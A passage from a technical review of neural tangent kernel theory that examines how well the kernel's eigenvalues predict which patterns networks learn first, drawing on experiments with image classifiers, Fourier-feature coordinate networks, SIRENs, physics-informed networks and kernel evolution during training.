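where $K(0)$ is the kernel value between a point and itself. For the two-layer ReLU network with biases, $K(0)$ is 3 in the normalisation used earlier. With 100 points, this raises the eigenvalue for frequency 3 from 0.0225 to 0.052, but the one for frequency 1 only from 0.70 to 0.73. Frequency 3 then takes 14 times as long to learn as frequency 1, instead of 31 times.

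Sampling narrows the gaps between the modes' learning speeds but, on average, preserves their order. The added speed comes from each point's influence on itself, so it improves the fit at the training points more than between them. A particular sample also mixes the waves slightly, and with few points this mixing can be larger than the eigenvalues of the slow modes.

With 4,096 points and the kernel held fixed, the errors followed the predicted curves closely for the first 200 steps. Over 2,000 steps, the errors at some higher frequencies drifted from the prediction. Once the error at one frequency has almost vanished, even a small leak from frequencies the network learns more slowly makes up much of what remains.

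Finite width has a similar effect. The initial kernel's error shrinks as one over the square root of the width, while the eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$, so by Kalvankar's bound the width must grow as $k^4$ to keep the same relative accuracy at frequency $k$. In the measured kernels, higher frequencies generally needed wider networks before the modes resembled the exact waves. Frequency 2 was an exception, and matched its exact waves better than the constant and frequency 1 matched theirs.

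Kalvankar then let the kernel change during training, at widths from 128 to 1,024, on a target that mixed frequencies 0 to 6. Early in training, the errors at lower frequencies still largely disappeared before those at higher ones. The changing kernel reached a lower final loss than the fixed kernel at widths 128 and 256, but a higher one at width 1,024.

### Training networks on their own modes

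In 2021, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran the most direct test on images. They relabelled the CIFAR-10 images using the eigenvectors of their untrained networks' kernels. For mode $j$, they labelled each image 1 or −1 according to the sign of the $j$th eigenvector at that image. Every task used the same images, so any difference in difficulty came from the labels.

The networks tested were LeNet, ResNet18 and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each was trained in both its ordinary and linearised forms for 100 passes through the data, using cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

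For all three networks, in both linearised and ordinary form, accuracy on held-out images fell progressively from the leading modes to the later ones. The theory predicts this for the linearised networks but doesn't guarantee it for the ordinary ones, whose kernels can change. On later modes, the ordinary networks also took more steps to reach a training loss of 0.01, and their weights ended further from their initial values.

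The pattern also appeared when the researchers replaced stochastic gradient descent with Adam. They tested only the two smaller networks on MNIST, because the kernel is demanding to compute, and again found that accuracy fell for later modes.

The kernel did not predict the accuracy of the ordinary networks, though. On the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, the linearised networks were much more accurate than the ordinary ones, even though earlier comparisons on standard image tasks had found the opposite. For LeNet on MNIST, the two accuracy curves crossed near mode 500. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' lower accuracy to their kernels, which rotate towards the training labels and can overfit them.

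### Are the kernel's own modes a fair test?

The accuracy comparison favours the linearised networks because each one keeps the kernel that produced its labels, while an ordinary network starts with that kernel but changes it during training. The result shows that changing the kernel can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't suggest that linearised networks would be more accurate on labels that their kernel didn't produce.

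The experiment is a fairer test of ranking, because an ordinary network could have learned modes 10 and 1,000 equally well once its kernel had changed. It did not learn them equally well. Some features of the design still limit the conclusions.

Taking the sign of a mode changes the target. With both scaled to length 1, the sign labels had an inner product of about 0.78 with the original mode, compared with about 0.0001 for unrelated vectors. About 61% of the labels' squared length (0.78²) therefore lies along the intended mode and 39% along others. This can matter for late modes. If 1% of the squared length fell on a mode with an eigenvalue 1,000 times as large, that mode would contribute about 16 times as much to the alignment as the intended one.

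Each network also learned only one mode, so the experiment ranks separate tasks by difficulty. This is slightly different from showing which part of a mixed target a network learns first. Kalvankar's experiments address that question, and so does the earlier experiment in which networks learned the linear part of a cat-or-horse task before the rest, but both used simpler patterns.

Finally, other measures of complexity might rank the tasks in the same order as the kernel does. The values of later modes probably differ more between similar images, and such labels would be harder for almost any learning method to fit. Separating these explanations would require pairs of tasks that the kernel and another measure rank in opposite orders.

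### Preferred input directions

A second set of tasks partly achieves this by using targets that are all equally simple in the ordinary sense. Each target is the sign of $v\cdot x$ for some direction $v$ in the space of images, so a flat boundary always separates the classes. Ortiz-Jiménez and others found in 2020 that convolutional networks nevertheless learn some of these tasks from far fewer examples than others. They called the directions, ranked from easiest to hardest, neural anisotropy directions.

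The 2021 work derived these directions from the tangent kernel. Suppose that the inputs come from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and take the linear target $g(x)=u\cdot x$, where $u$ has length 1. The alignment formula from earlier gives

$$\alpha(g)=\big\|\mathbb E[\nabla_\theta f(x)\,x^\top]\,u\big\|^2.$$

For normally distributed inputs, averaging a function multiplied by $x$ gives the same result as averaging the function's derivative with respect to $x$, a fact known as Stein's lemma. Therefore

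$$\alpha(g)=\|Mu\|^2,\qquad M=\mathbb E\big[\nabla^2_{x,\theta}f(x)\big].$$

The matrix $M$ has one row per weight and one column per input coordinate. Each entry is a mixed derivative, which measures how much changing that weight alters the slope of the output along that coordinate. The preferred directions are the right singular vectors of $M$, and their alignments are the squared singular values.

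For example, consider a model with two inputs and weights $w$ and $v$:

$$f(x)=w(x_1+x_2)+0.1\,v(x_1-x_2).$$

The rows of $M$ are $(1,1)$ and $(0.1,-0.1)$. The alignment is 2 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and 0.02 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The model can represent both the sum and the difference of the inputs, but in the lazy regime it learns the sum 100 times as fast. A convolutional network that blurs or averages neighbouring pixels has a similar bias. A fully connected network at infinite width does not, because its kernel treats all directions alike.

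To find the directions for LeNet and ResNet18, the researchers computed $M$ at a single blank input instead of averaging over many inputs, which made no significant difference. They also replaced ReLU with the smooth GELU activation, because ReLU's derivative is discontinuous.

They then built a dataset for each direction $u$ they tested, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples. Each example's coordinate along $u$ was exactly 1 or −1, matching its label, and its coordinates along all the other directions were random noise. Convolutional networks were again more accurate on the directions with higher predicted alignment. This time, the ordinary networks were much more accurate than the linearised ones, even though the researchers had chosen the directions using the linearised networks' kernel.

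### A forecast of rank is not a forecast of accuracy

The two experiments rank the tasks by difficulty in the same order but differ on which form of the network does better. A ranking stays the same under any distortion that keeps modes with larger eigenvalues ahead. In the experiments of Karkada and colleagues, for example, the kernel gave the wrong training times but put them in the correct order. Predicting accuracy also requires getting the sizes of the effects right.

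The size of the training set also affects the accuracy gap between ordinary networks and their linearised versions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the same three architectures to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. The test accuracies were 67.6% for the fully connected network, 75.0% for LeNet and 81.4% for ResNet18. Ordinary networks did better on this task, but mostly with large training sets. With few examples, a network can fit the data without moving its weights far, so the linear approximation stays accurate.

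To linearise ResNet18, the researchers fixed its batch normalisation at the initial values, which in effect switched it off. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from that change rather than from the linearisation itself.

These results support using the initial kernel to predict which of two labellings of the same images will be harder for a given network to learn, but not to predict a test score or whether a linearised network would do better than the original.

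### Later tests on other architectures

The relabelling experiment used networks designed between the 1950s and 2015. Later work has tested related predictions on other tasks and on diffusion models, but using measurements other than the kernel's eigenvectors.

*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) extends the study of preferred directions to a nonlinear task. The two classes form concentric circles in a plane, and all other input directions contain noise. Fully connected networks with one sufficiently wide hidden layer learned to separate the circles in any plane, but the far larger ResNet18 seldom generalised in randomly chosen planes.

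To explain this failure, they measured the average geometry, the matrix $\mathbb E[\nabla_xf\,\nabla_xf^\top]$ averaged over random networks and inputs. Its leading eigenvectors are the input directions to which untrained networks are most sensitive. In the two-weight example above, with random weights of variance 1, it gives the same directions and values, 2 and 0.02, as the method based on mixed derivatives.

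ResNet18 generalised only when both axes of the plane lay along directions with substantial sensitivity. When one axis did not, it reduced its training loss by fitting noise in the directions it could use. Movahedi and colleagues argue that training changes a network's sensitivity only within directions present in its initial geometry. If so, a direction that is almost absent at initialisation stays hard to learn even if the network's kernel changes.

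Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, looked for preferred directions in diffusion models, which generate images by repeatedly removing noise. They tested a convolutional U-Net and a diffusion transformer. For each architecture, they multiplied the untrained network's output by its own transpose and estimated the average of this product from a million random initialisations. They used this average matrix in place of the tangent kernel, then trained models on small datasets in which all the images varied along just one of its eigenvectors.

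The eigenvalues predicted the quality of the generated images, but the order was the reverse of the one for classifiers. Both architectures modelled the directions with small eigenvalues best. For the U-Net, these were mostly high frequencies, so it did worst on the low frequencies that networks usually learn first.

An analysis of a linear model suggests why. The average error shrinks at the same rate along every direction except the one with the smallest eigenvalue. But near the end of training, random variation between batches keeps disturbing the weights, and the disturbance is proportional to the eigenvalue, so directions with large eigenvalues keep more error. Floros and colleagues leave open how this fits with the results for classifiers.

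The same order held on real images. When the pixel space of MNIST, CelebA-HQ and CIFAR-10 was rotated so that most of the variation lay along small-eigenvalue directions, the U-Net's samples matched the data better on all three datasets. Without the rotation, a considerable fraction of the MNIST samples contained no digit.

The transformer's directions were harder to rank because many of them shared an eigenvalue. The number of distinct eigenvalues can't exceed the number of patches in an image. A 16 × 16 image divided into 4 × 4 patches has 256 directions but at most 16 distinct eigenvalues. The models were also small, the images were at most 56 × 56 pixels, and the researchers make no claims about large commercial systems.

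Equal eigenvalues also limit what the kernel can predict about fully connected networks. When inputs are normally distributed with equal variance in all directions, the product $x_1x_2$ and an even mixture of thousands of such products have the same eigenvalue, so the kernel predicts that they are equally hard to learn. But *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) notes that networks that learn features can learn sparse polynomials, which involve only a few input directions, from far fewer examples and training steps than a fixed kernel needs. Such a network could learn the single product much more easily than the mixture.

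## If a designer changes the spectrum, does the order of learning follow?

A network may learn a later mode badly because the mode's eigenvalue is small or because the mode is hard for any learner. A designer can separate these explanations by keeping the target fixed and changing the kernel. If eigenvalues predict the order of learning, raising a mode's eigenvalue should make the network learn it sooner. This prediction works well for networks that fit a function of a few coordinates, but much less well for ranking image classifiers.

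### Why a network that stores an image blurs it

A coordinate network takes a position, such as the two coordinates of a pixel, and outputs the colour there. Training fits it to a single image, making it a compact, continuous copy. Plain fully connected networks produce blurry copies because edges and fine texture consist of high frequencies, which have small eigenvalues. On the circle, the two-layer ReLU network without biases takes 146 times as long to learn frequency 8 as frequency 1, and about 160,000 times as long to learn frequency 256, the highest frequency that 512 pixels can show.

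The standard remedy comes from Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*. Before the position $v$ enters the network, a fixed formula turns it into a list of waves:

$$\gamma(v)=\big[a_1\cos(2\pi b_1\cdot v),\,a_1\sin(2\pi b_1\cdot v),\,\dots,\,a_m\cos(2\pi b_m\cdot v),\,a_m\sin(2\pi b_m\cdot v)\big].$$

The $b_j$ are frequencies and the $a_j$ are their strengths. The inner product of two such lists depends only on the difference between the positions:

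$$\gamma(v)\cdot\gamma(v')=\sum_j a_j^2\cos\big(2\pi b_j\cdot(v-v')\big).$$

If the squared strengths add up to 1, every list has length 1 and this sum is the cosine $u$ in the kernel formula $K(u)$. The new kernel is therefore the same everywhere in the image, whereas a plain coordinate network's kernel depends on where the inputs lie relative to the origin. Tancik and colleagues found that a plain network could fit a bump centred at zero but fit it poorly when they moved it to one side.

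For a one-dimensional position between 0 and 1, using only the frequency $b=1$ wraps the interval around the circle and gives the eigenvalues already worked out. For the two-layer ReLU network, adding a second frequency, $b=8$, with equal strength changes these eigenvalues as follows.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue with $b=1$ | Eigenvalue with $b=1$ and $b=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.04 |
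| 4 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.07 |

The network now learns frequency 8 as fast as frequency 1. Frequencies 7 and 9 also become learnable, because the $u^2$ term in the kernel multiplies the two waves, which produces waves at the difference and sum of their frequencies. But the eigenvalues still add up to 2, so the network learns low frequencies more slowly. Frequency 4 is far from both input frequencies and loses most of its eigenvalue, so a useful mapping needs many frequencies that cover the target's frequency range.

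### Testing the forecast by widening the spectrum

Tancik and colleagues tested this on one-dimensional signals. They trained four-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer on 32 samples of a signal. The network inputs used the frequencies 1 to 16 with strengths $a_j=1/j^p$, so a smaller $p$ strengthens the high frequencies. Changing $p$ from one finite value to another is a clean intervention because it changes only the strengths of the input entries and keeps their number the same.

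The order of learning followed the kernel. With a narrow spectrum, the networks learned the low frequencies faster but essentially never learned the high ones, while with a wide spectrum they learned all of them. The kernel's formula for the outputs over time also accurately predicted how each change in $p$ would affect the training and test losses.

Training loss kept falling as the spectrum widened, but test loss was lowest at $p=1$ and then rose. The conservation law fixes total learnability, so widening the spectrum moves some of it to frequencies that the signal hardly contains. The network then uses those frequencies to fit part of the training data, which produces false detail between the samples.

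In two or more dimensions, covering every frequency takes too many features, so Tancik and colleagues drew the frequencies $b_j$ at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation mattered much more than the shape of the distribution. Normal, uniform and Laplace distributions all gave the same curve of test error against standard deviation. The output was blurred when the standard deviation was too small and noisy when it was too large.

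For the main image tests, they trained on a quarter of the pixels of each 512 × 512 image and measured the error on other pixels. They tuned $\sigma$ on 16 images and tested on 16 more. The best values were 10 for photographs and 14 for images of text, which have sharper edges. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where an increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. It also includes the result for reconstructing three-dimensional brain scans from simulated magnetic resonance (MRI) measurements.

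| Input mapping | Photographs | Text | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.32 | 18.40 | 26.14 |
| One frequency per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 | 28.58 |
| Horizontal and vertical waves only | 24.95 | 27.57 | 32.23 |
| Random waves in all directions | 25.57 | 30.47 | 34.51 |

Random features cut the squared error to about a quarter for photographs and a sixteenth for text. These networks had only 256 units per layer and were trained with Adam, so the constant-kernel theory doesn't strictly apply to them, but it correctly predicts the direction of the effect.

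The third row shows that the choice of frequencies also affects which wave directions a network learns easily. Its mapping, positional encoding, contains only waves along the coordinate axes. When Tancik and colleagues trained networks on images of a single wave, those with positional encoding did well on horizontal and vertical waves and worse on diagonal ones. Networks with random features did about equally well at every angle.

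Training does not find a good spectrum by itself. When the researchers let Adam adjust the $a_j$ and $b_j$ along with the weights, the frequencies barely moved and the results did not improve. For small one-dimensional problems, they could instead choose the $a_j$ before training by minimising the test error that the kernel predicts. The resulting networks did as well as the best of those with $a_j=1/j^p$.

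### Sine activations and the modes as a dictionary

Replacing ReLU with a sine function can also widen the spectrum. In these networks, known as SIRENs, a constant $\omega_0$ multiplies the first layer's output before the sine, so a larger $\omega_0$ gives higher initial frequencies. In *A Structured Dictionary Perspective on Implicit Neural Representations*, Yüce, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2021) compared settings of $\omega_0$ using the empirical kernel at initialisation, treating its modes as a dictionary of basis functions. An image should be easy to learn if a combination of a few modes with large eigenvalues nearly reproduces it.

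They computed the modes on a 64 × 64 pixel grid and measured how much of the energy of 100 face photographs lay in the leading ones. At very low $\omega_0$, most of the energy was in modes with small eigenvalues. Raising $\omega_0$ moved energy to the leading modes, but above 40 those modes oscillated too fast to resemble faces, and the energy moved back to modes with small eigenvalues. After training on half the pixels of each image, networks whose leading modes held more of the photographs' energy reconstructed the unseen pixels better.

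Yüce and colleagues found the same result for networks with Fourier features, but they compared these networks after only three training steps. This comparison is a good test of learning speed early in training, when the kernel has had little time to change, but a weak test of final quality.

They also trained a SIREN on its own modes, one at a time. After 2,000 steps, reconstruction quality was lower for later modes, as it had been for the relabelled CIFAR-10 images. This time the targets were the modes themselves, not their signs, which removes one complication of the earlier experiment.

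If the spectrum is too wide, a network can fit its training samples but add false frequencies between them. Yüce and colleagues trained SIRENs on 128 evenly spaced samples of a wave with 23 cycles. With $\omega_0=300$, the network matched every sample, but its output also contained a wave with 105 cycles. Since 23 and 105 add up to 128, waves at these two frequencies can have the same values at every sample. With $\omega_0=30$, the extra wave disappeared. Both networks fitted the data, and only the implicit bias set by $\omega_0$ determined which function they learned.

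### Starting weights that already contain faces

A designer can choose the initial weights instead of drawing them at random. Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks to find starting weights from which it can learn a new task quickly. After Yüce and colleagues applied it to thousands of face photographs, the leading modes of the kernel looked like faces. Almost all the energy of new face images lay along those modes, and the network learned the images much faster and filled in unseen pixels better.

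Part of the difference in speed could come from the optimiser, because the meta-learned networks used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and the randomly initialised ones used Adam with a rate of 0.0001. But a control experiment supports the kernel explanation. Ordinary training on one face also changed the modes, which came to resemble that face, including its edges and textures. The energy of other faces then moved towards the small-eigenvalue modes, and the network learned those faces more slowly than from random weights. The longer it had trained on the first face, the worse it did on the others. The kernel therefore predicted whether pretraining would help or hurt.

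A kernel built only from coordinates encodes no such information about what images depict. Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Reboot*, compared infinite-width kernel regression with a trained coordinate network on a photograph of a flower. When both had all the pixels, the kernel reproduced the image almost exactly, at 101.79 decibels, while the network reached 32.12 after 1,000 steps. An invertible kernel matrix guarantees such a fit, so the result is little evidence of how well the kernel predicts unseen pixels.

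Filling a circular hole in an image was a harder test. The kernel still scored higher inside the hole, at 12.07 decibels against 9.03, but it left a blur with rough edges, while the network produced flower-like shapes. Mallak and colleagues judged the network's picture visually superior. Squared error favours a smooth guess over plausible detail in the wrong place, so the scores don't contradict that judgement.

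### When the loss contains a differential equation

The loss can also change the spectrum. An MRI scanner measures only some of an image's frequencies. Tancik and colleagues showed that if a matrix $A$ turns the image into the measurements, $KA^\top A$ replaces $K$ in the equation for the training error. The loss gives no training signal for frequencies that the scanner doesn't measure.

Differential equations have a stronger effect. A physics-informed neural network takes a position, and often a time, and outputs a physical quantity such as temperature. One part of its loss penalises outputs that violate a differential equation inside a region. Another penalises wrong values at the boundary. Wang, Yu and Perdikaris (2020), in *When and why PINNs fail to train*, derived the tangent kernel for this combined loss:

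$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}u\\ \mathcal Lu\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}K_{uu}&K_{ur}\\K_{ru}&K_{rr}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u-g\\ \mathcal Lu-f\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the top row, $u$ is the network's output at the boundary, where it should equal $g$. $\mathcal L$ is the differential operator, and $\mathcal Lu$ should equal $f$ inside the region. $K_{uu}$ is the usual kernel matrix for the boundary points. $K_{rr}$ contains inner products of the gradients of $\mathcal Lu$, and the other two blocks link the boundary error to the error inside the region.

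When a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation is trained on the one-dimensional Poisson equation $u''=f$, its tangent kernel provably becomes deterministic and stays constant during training as the width grows. The proof assumes that the weights and the total training signal stay bounded.

The two diagonal blocks can differ greatly in size because differentiation enlarges fast waves. The second derivative of $\sin4\pi x$ is about 158 times as large as the wave. In a network with 100 hidden units, the eigenvalues of $K_{rr}$ were much larger than those of $K_{uu}$. The network therefore learned to satisfy the equation long before it matched the boundary values. Many functions satisfy the equation but are wrong at the boundary.

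To fix this, the researchers multiplied the boundary loss by the ratio of the two blocks' traces (the sums of their eigenvalues), which was about 100 at initialisation. After 40,000 steps, the error relative to the size of the true solution was 0.0016, compared with 0.24 without the weight. They also tried weights from 1 to 500, running each ten times. The error fell rapidly as the weight rose to about 100 and then fluctuated, so the value computed from the kernel was close to the best one they found by trial.

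They attribute the less stable results at larger weights to imaginary eigenvalues. Positive weights can't produce those, because the weighted matrix has the same eigenvalues as a symmetric matrix, and those are all real. A more likely cause is that a larger weight raises the largest eigenvalue, which brings a fixed learning rate closer to its stability limit.

Their second example was the wave equation $u_{tt}=4u_{xx}$, where the subscripts are derivatives in time and space. Applying $u_{tt}-4u_{xx}$ to the wave $\sin(kx)\cos(\omega t)$ multiplies the wave by $4k^2-\omega^2$, which is zero when $\omega=2k$. Both waves in the true solution satisfy this condition, so the equation's part of the loss is zero however large they are. Only the initial and boundary conditions determine their size, and the kernel block for the output's values at the initial and boundary points was the smallest of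 the three. An ordinary network with five hidden layers ended with a relative error of 0.45, which reweighting reduced to 0.0017.

This second success depended on more than the initial kernel, because the eigenvalues grew early in training and the method recomputed the weights every 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues also note that reweighting doesn't remove spectral bias. Multiplying $K_{uu}$ by 100 speeds up all its modes by the same factor, so the ratio between the fast and slow modes' learning speeds doesn't change.

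### Later work on physics-informed networks

To change the relative speeds of the frequencies, a designer has to alter the network or its starting weights. Molina, Perdikaris and colleagues (2026), in *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks*, derived how to choose the weights. Ignoring the boundary, the error $r$ in the solution follows

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-K\,\mathcal D^*\mathcal D\,r,$$

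where $\mathcal D$ is the differential operator and $\mathcal D^*$ its adjoint (the counterpart of a matrix transpose). For a linear equation with constant coefficients, $\mathcal D^*\mathcal D$ multiplies each frequency by a known number. For the Poisson equation in one dimension, that number is proportional to the fourth power of the frequency. The learning speed at each frequency is then governed mainly by this number multiplied by the density of initial weights at that frequency.

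The operator can therefore offset or reverse the usual preference for low frequencies. Molina and colleagues choose the density of the initial weights to even out the product. They report better accuracy across frequencies without extra computation during training, including for nonlinear equations, deeper networks and Adam, none of which their derivation covers. No choice of density can help where the operator's number is zero, as it is for the waves in the previous example.

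Theory is less developed for the full loss, which includes the boundary term. Jin and Wu (2026), in *On the extreme eigenvalues of the Gram Matrix in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, cite a proof by Gan and colleagues that a loss with a single differential operator doesn't make the eigenvalues decay faster than those of the ordinary kernel. But a practical problem has at least two operators, one for the equation and one for the boundary. Jin and Wu give the first explicit bounds on the largest and smallest eigenvalues in that case, for the Poisson equation and two-layer networks whose activation is a power of ReLU. These bounds constrain how quickly the fastest and slowest patterns are learned but don't identify those patterns.

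*Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis to Probe Convergence in Physics-informed Neural Solvers* (2025) derives the kernel for physics-informed Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions. *Training Deep Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) compares two ways of setting these networks' initial weights. With the default, the kernel's eigenvalues tended to shrink or collapse during training, and large networks failed on two of the test functions, with errors larger than the functions themselves. With the proposed alternative, the kernels of large networks developed a spectrum that fell off smoothly over several orders of magnitude. The spectrum may help explain the failures, but the starting weights could have affected both.

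Fourier features are now often used within larger systems, which makes their effect harder to isolate. *GAC-PINN* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2026) combines Fourier features, which reshape the kernel's spectrum, with a method that moves training points towards steep regions and a formula that builds in the boundary values. The full system reached relative errors of about 0.00017 on the Burgers equation, which models shock waves, and 0.00003 on a sharply peaked Poisson problem. The combination works, but these results don't separate the effect of the spectrum from that of the other two changes.

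### Ranking image classifiers without training them

Architecture search looks for the best design among thousands of candidate networks. Scoring each candidate from its initial kernel would be much faster than training it. Chen, Gong and Wang (2021) proposed such a score in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*. Their method, TE-NAS, combines the kernel's condition number, $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$, with a count of the linear regions into which a ReLU network divides its input space. The condition number is roughly the number of steps gradient descent needs to learn the slowest mode.

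They tested the scores on NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 small image classifiers with known accuracies. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between condition number and test accuracy was −0.42. If there are no ties, the network with the lower condition number was more accurate in 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the count of linear pieces strengthened the correlation to 0.64, or 82% of pairs ranked correctly. Much of the method's success therefore came from the count of linear pieces, which is not computed from the kernel.

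In *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2022) re-examined the condition number and other scores computed from the initial kernel. They concluded that these scores can't reliably estimate the performance of modern architectures without some training, because the kernels of those networks change too much during training. Their own score, which compares the kernel with the labels, correlated usefully with performance only after a short period of training.

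Even with a constant kernel, the condition number would be a poor guide to accuracy, because it doesn't depend on the labels. Suppose two networks have the same two modes, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 in the first network and 0.1 and 10 in the second. Both have a condition number of 100, but if the labels lie along the first mode, the first network learns them 100 times as fast. The condition number also depends only on the largest eigenvalue, which often belongs to a nearly constant mode, and the smallest, which is the hardest to compute accurately.

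Most of these problems don't arise when a network fits an image or a physical solution. The coordinates cover a low-dimensional space densely, so the modes are close to waves, and the designer knows roughly which frequencies the target contains. The mapping can change the relative speed of two frequencies more than a hundredfold, as in the example with $b=8$, so a somewhat inaccurate forecast can still give the right order. The network also mainly has to reproduce one function, so its success depends largely on how fast it learns.

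An image classifier has thousands of input dimensions, and its designer doesn't know in advance which modes separate the classes. Candidate architectures can also differ in accuracy by only a few percentage points, and the designer cares about how well they label new images, not how fast they fit the training images. Even a score that uses the labels can rank networks wrongly. ResNet18 was the most accurate of the three networks in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, but label energy would have ranked it last.

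## How does the kernel change during training, and does a later kernel forecast better?

The kernel of an ordinary image classifier changes fastest during the first few passes through the data, mainly by strengthening patterns that match the labels. A kernel measured after this change describes the trained network much better than the initial kernel does. But measuring it takes labels and some training, so it can't replace a forecast made before training. Fine-tuning a pretrained network is a partial exception, because much of the change has already happened during pretraining on other data.

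### What moves the kernel

The small model that showed the effect of width also shows what else moves the kernel. Multiply its output by a factor $\alpha$ and give the initial weights variance $\sigma^2$:

$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_iv_i\,x.$$

Each small step changes every $u_i$ by some multiple of $v_i$, and every $v_i$ by the same multiple of $u_i$. If the slope starts near zero and training raises it to $s$, these steps together make the kernel grow by the factor

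$$\sqrt{1+\frac{s^2}{n\,\alpha^2\sigma^4}}.$$

A wider network, a larger output scale, or larger initial weights therefore keep the kernel closer to its initial value, while a larger target moves it further. The kernel barely changed in the earlier example with 10,000 copies, but if $\sigma$ is 0.1 instead of 1, it grows about fourfold by the time the slope reaches 4.

*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Seleznova and Kutyniok that a deep network's kernel changes during training for some variances of the initial weights, known as the chaotic phase. When a network is deep relative to its width, its initial kernel also varies greatly from one random initialization to another.

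With very small steps, the learning rate affects only the speed of training. Larger steps can also change the network's final kernel. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, found that higher learning rates tended to align the kernel more strongly with the labels.

The kernel changes only while the weights do. Under the squared loss, the weights stop changing once the network fits every example, but under cross-entropy they never stop, so the kernel can keep changing for as long as training continues.

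### The scaling that keeps feature learning at any width

Setting $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$ in the small model makes the output an average over the copies and removes $n$ from the growth factor. With $\sigma=1$, the kernel grows about fourfold by the time the slope reaches 4, whether the model has a hundred copies or a million. The kernel is also smaller by a factor of $n$, so the learning rate has to be $n$ times as large to train at the same speed.

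For networks with one hidden layer, this is the maximal update parametrisation of Yang and Hu, also called the mean-field scaling.

### Fast change, then slow drift

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network through 200 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices as

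$$1-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F},$$

which ignores overall scale and so registers only a change of shape. The kernel changed rapidly for two to three epochs and then drifted at a slow, steady rate. The pattern was the same when they kept the learning rate constant, so the slowdown didn't come from the usual practice of lowering it late in training.

To find out when the kernel becomes useful, the researchers trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearised it there, and then trained only the linearised version. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error from linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched the fully trained network. The comparison slightly favours the linearised networks, because the researchers stopped training each one when its test error was lowest.

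Fixed-kernel theory assumes small training steps as well as a very wide network, so large steps might have caused the early gap. Fort and colleagues checked this by switching the ordinary network to a very low learning rate. It still beat the linearised version, but only when the switch came in the first few epochs. When the switch came later, the kernel at that point described slow training well.

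The rapid phase also limits what anyone could predict from the initial kernel. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders. Copies made in the first couple of epochs ended in separate low-loss regions, with a barrier of higher error between them. Their final kernels also differed more from each other than those of copies made later. Two runs can therefore start with the same kernel and finish with different ones because of the order of the training examples.

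Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the kernel keeps evolving through most of training, and contrasted this with earlier suggestions that it stabilises after a few epochs. Their finding is consistent with the slow drift that Fort and colleagues measured, in which the kernel keeps changing after its speed settles early in training.

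### Growing alignment with the labels

In one experiment by Baratin and colleagues, a six-layer network learned to tell whether points in a square lay inside a central disc. As it trained, the leading eigenfunctions of its kernel came to show the disc's circular edge. The 20th eigenvalue also fell from 1.5% to 0.2% of the largest, so the kernel was concentrating on fewer patterns.

The kernel's eigenvalues also became concentrated when VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10. The stacked kernel, computed for 100 images and ten classes with the average gradient removed, had 1,000 eigenvalues. By the time the network fitted all its training labels, the largest and average eigenvalues had each grown more than a hundredfold, and the 40 largest made up over 70% of the total. The effective rank, defined here as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of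 the total, had fallen below 10% of its initial value.

They measured alignment with the labels using a version of the availability score described earlier, computed after centring so that a constant mode can't inflate it. The score rose throughout training, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. It passed 0.5, out of a maximum of 1, in several of VGG19's middle layers.

On image tasks with some random labels, training aligns the kernel more closely with the correct labels than with the random ones. When Baratin and colleagues added 1,000 randomly labelled digits to 10,000 ordinary MNIST images, alignment rose faster and higher on the ordinary images. When they randomised many of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the kernel aligned more closely with the correct labels of test images than with the partly random training labels. Later in training, as the network began to fit the random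 labels and its test accuracy fell, the kernel's effective rank rose again.

### Alignment before the loss falls

When the kernel changes during training, there is normally no simple formula for the final function, because each stage of training uses a different kernel. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, identified a case in which the final kernel alone is enough for such a formula. In this case, which they call silent alignment, the network starts with very small weights, and the kernel's eigenvectors turn towards the task before the loss has fallen noticeably. After that, the kernel only grows in scale.

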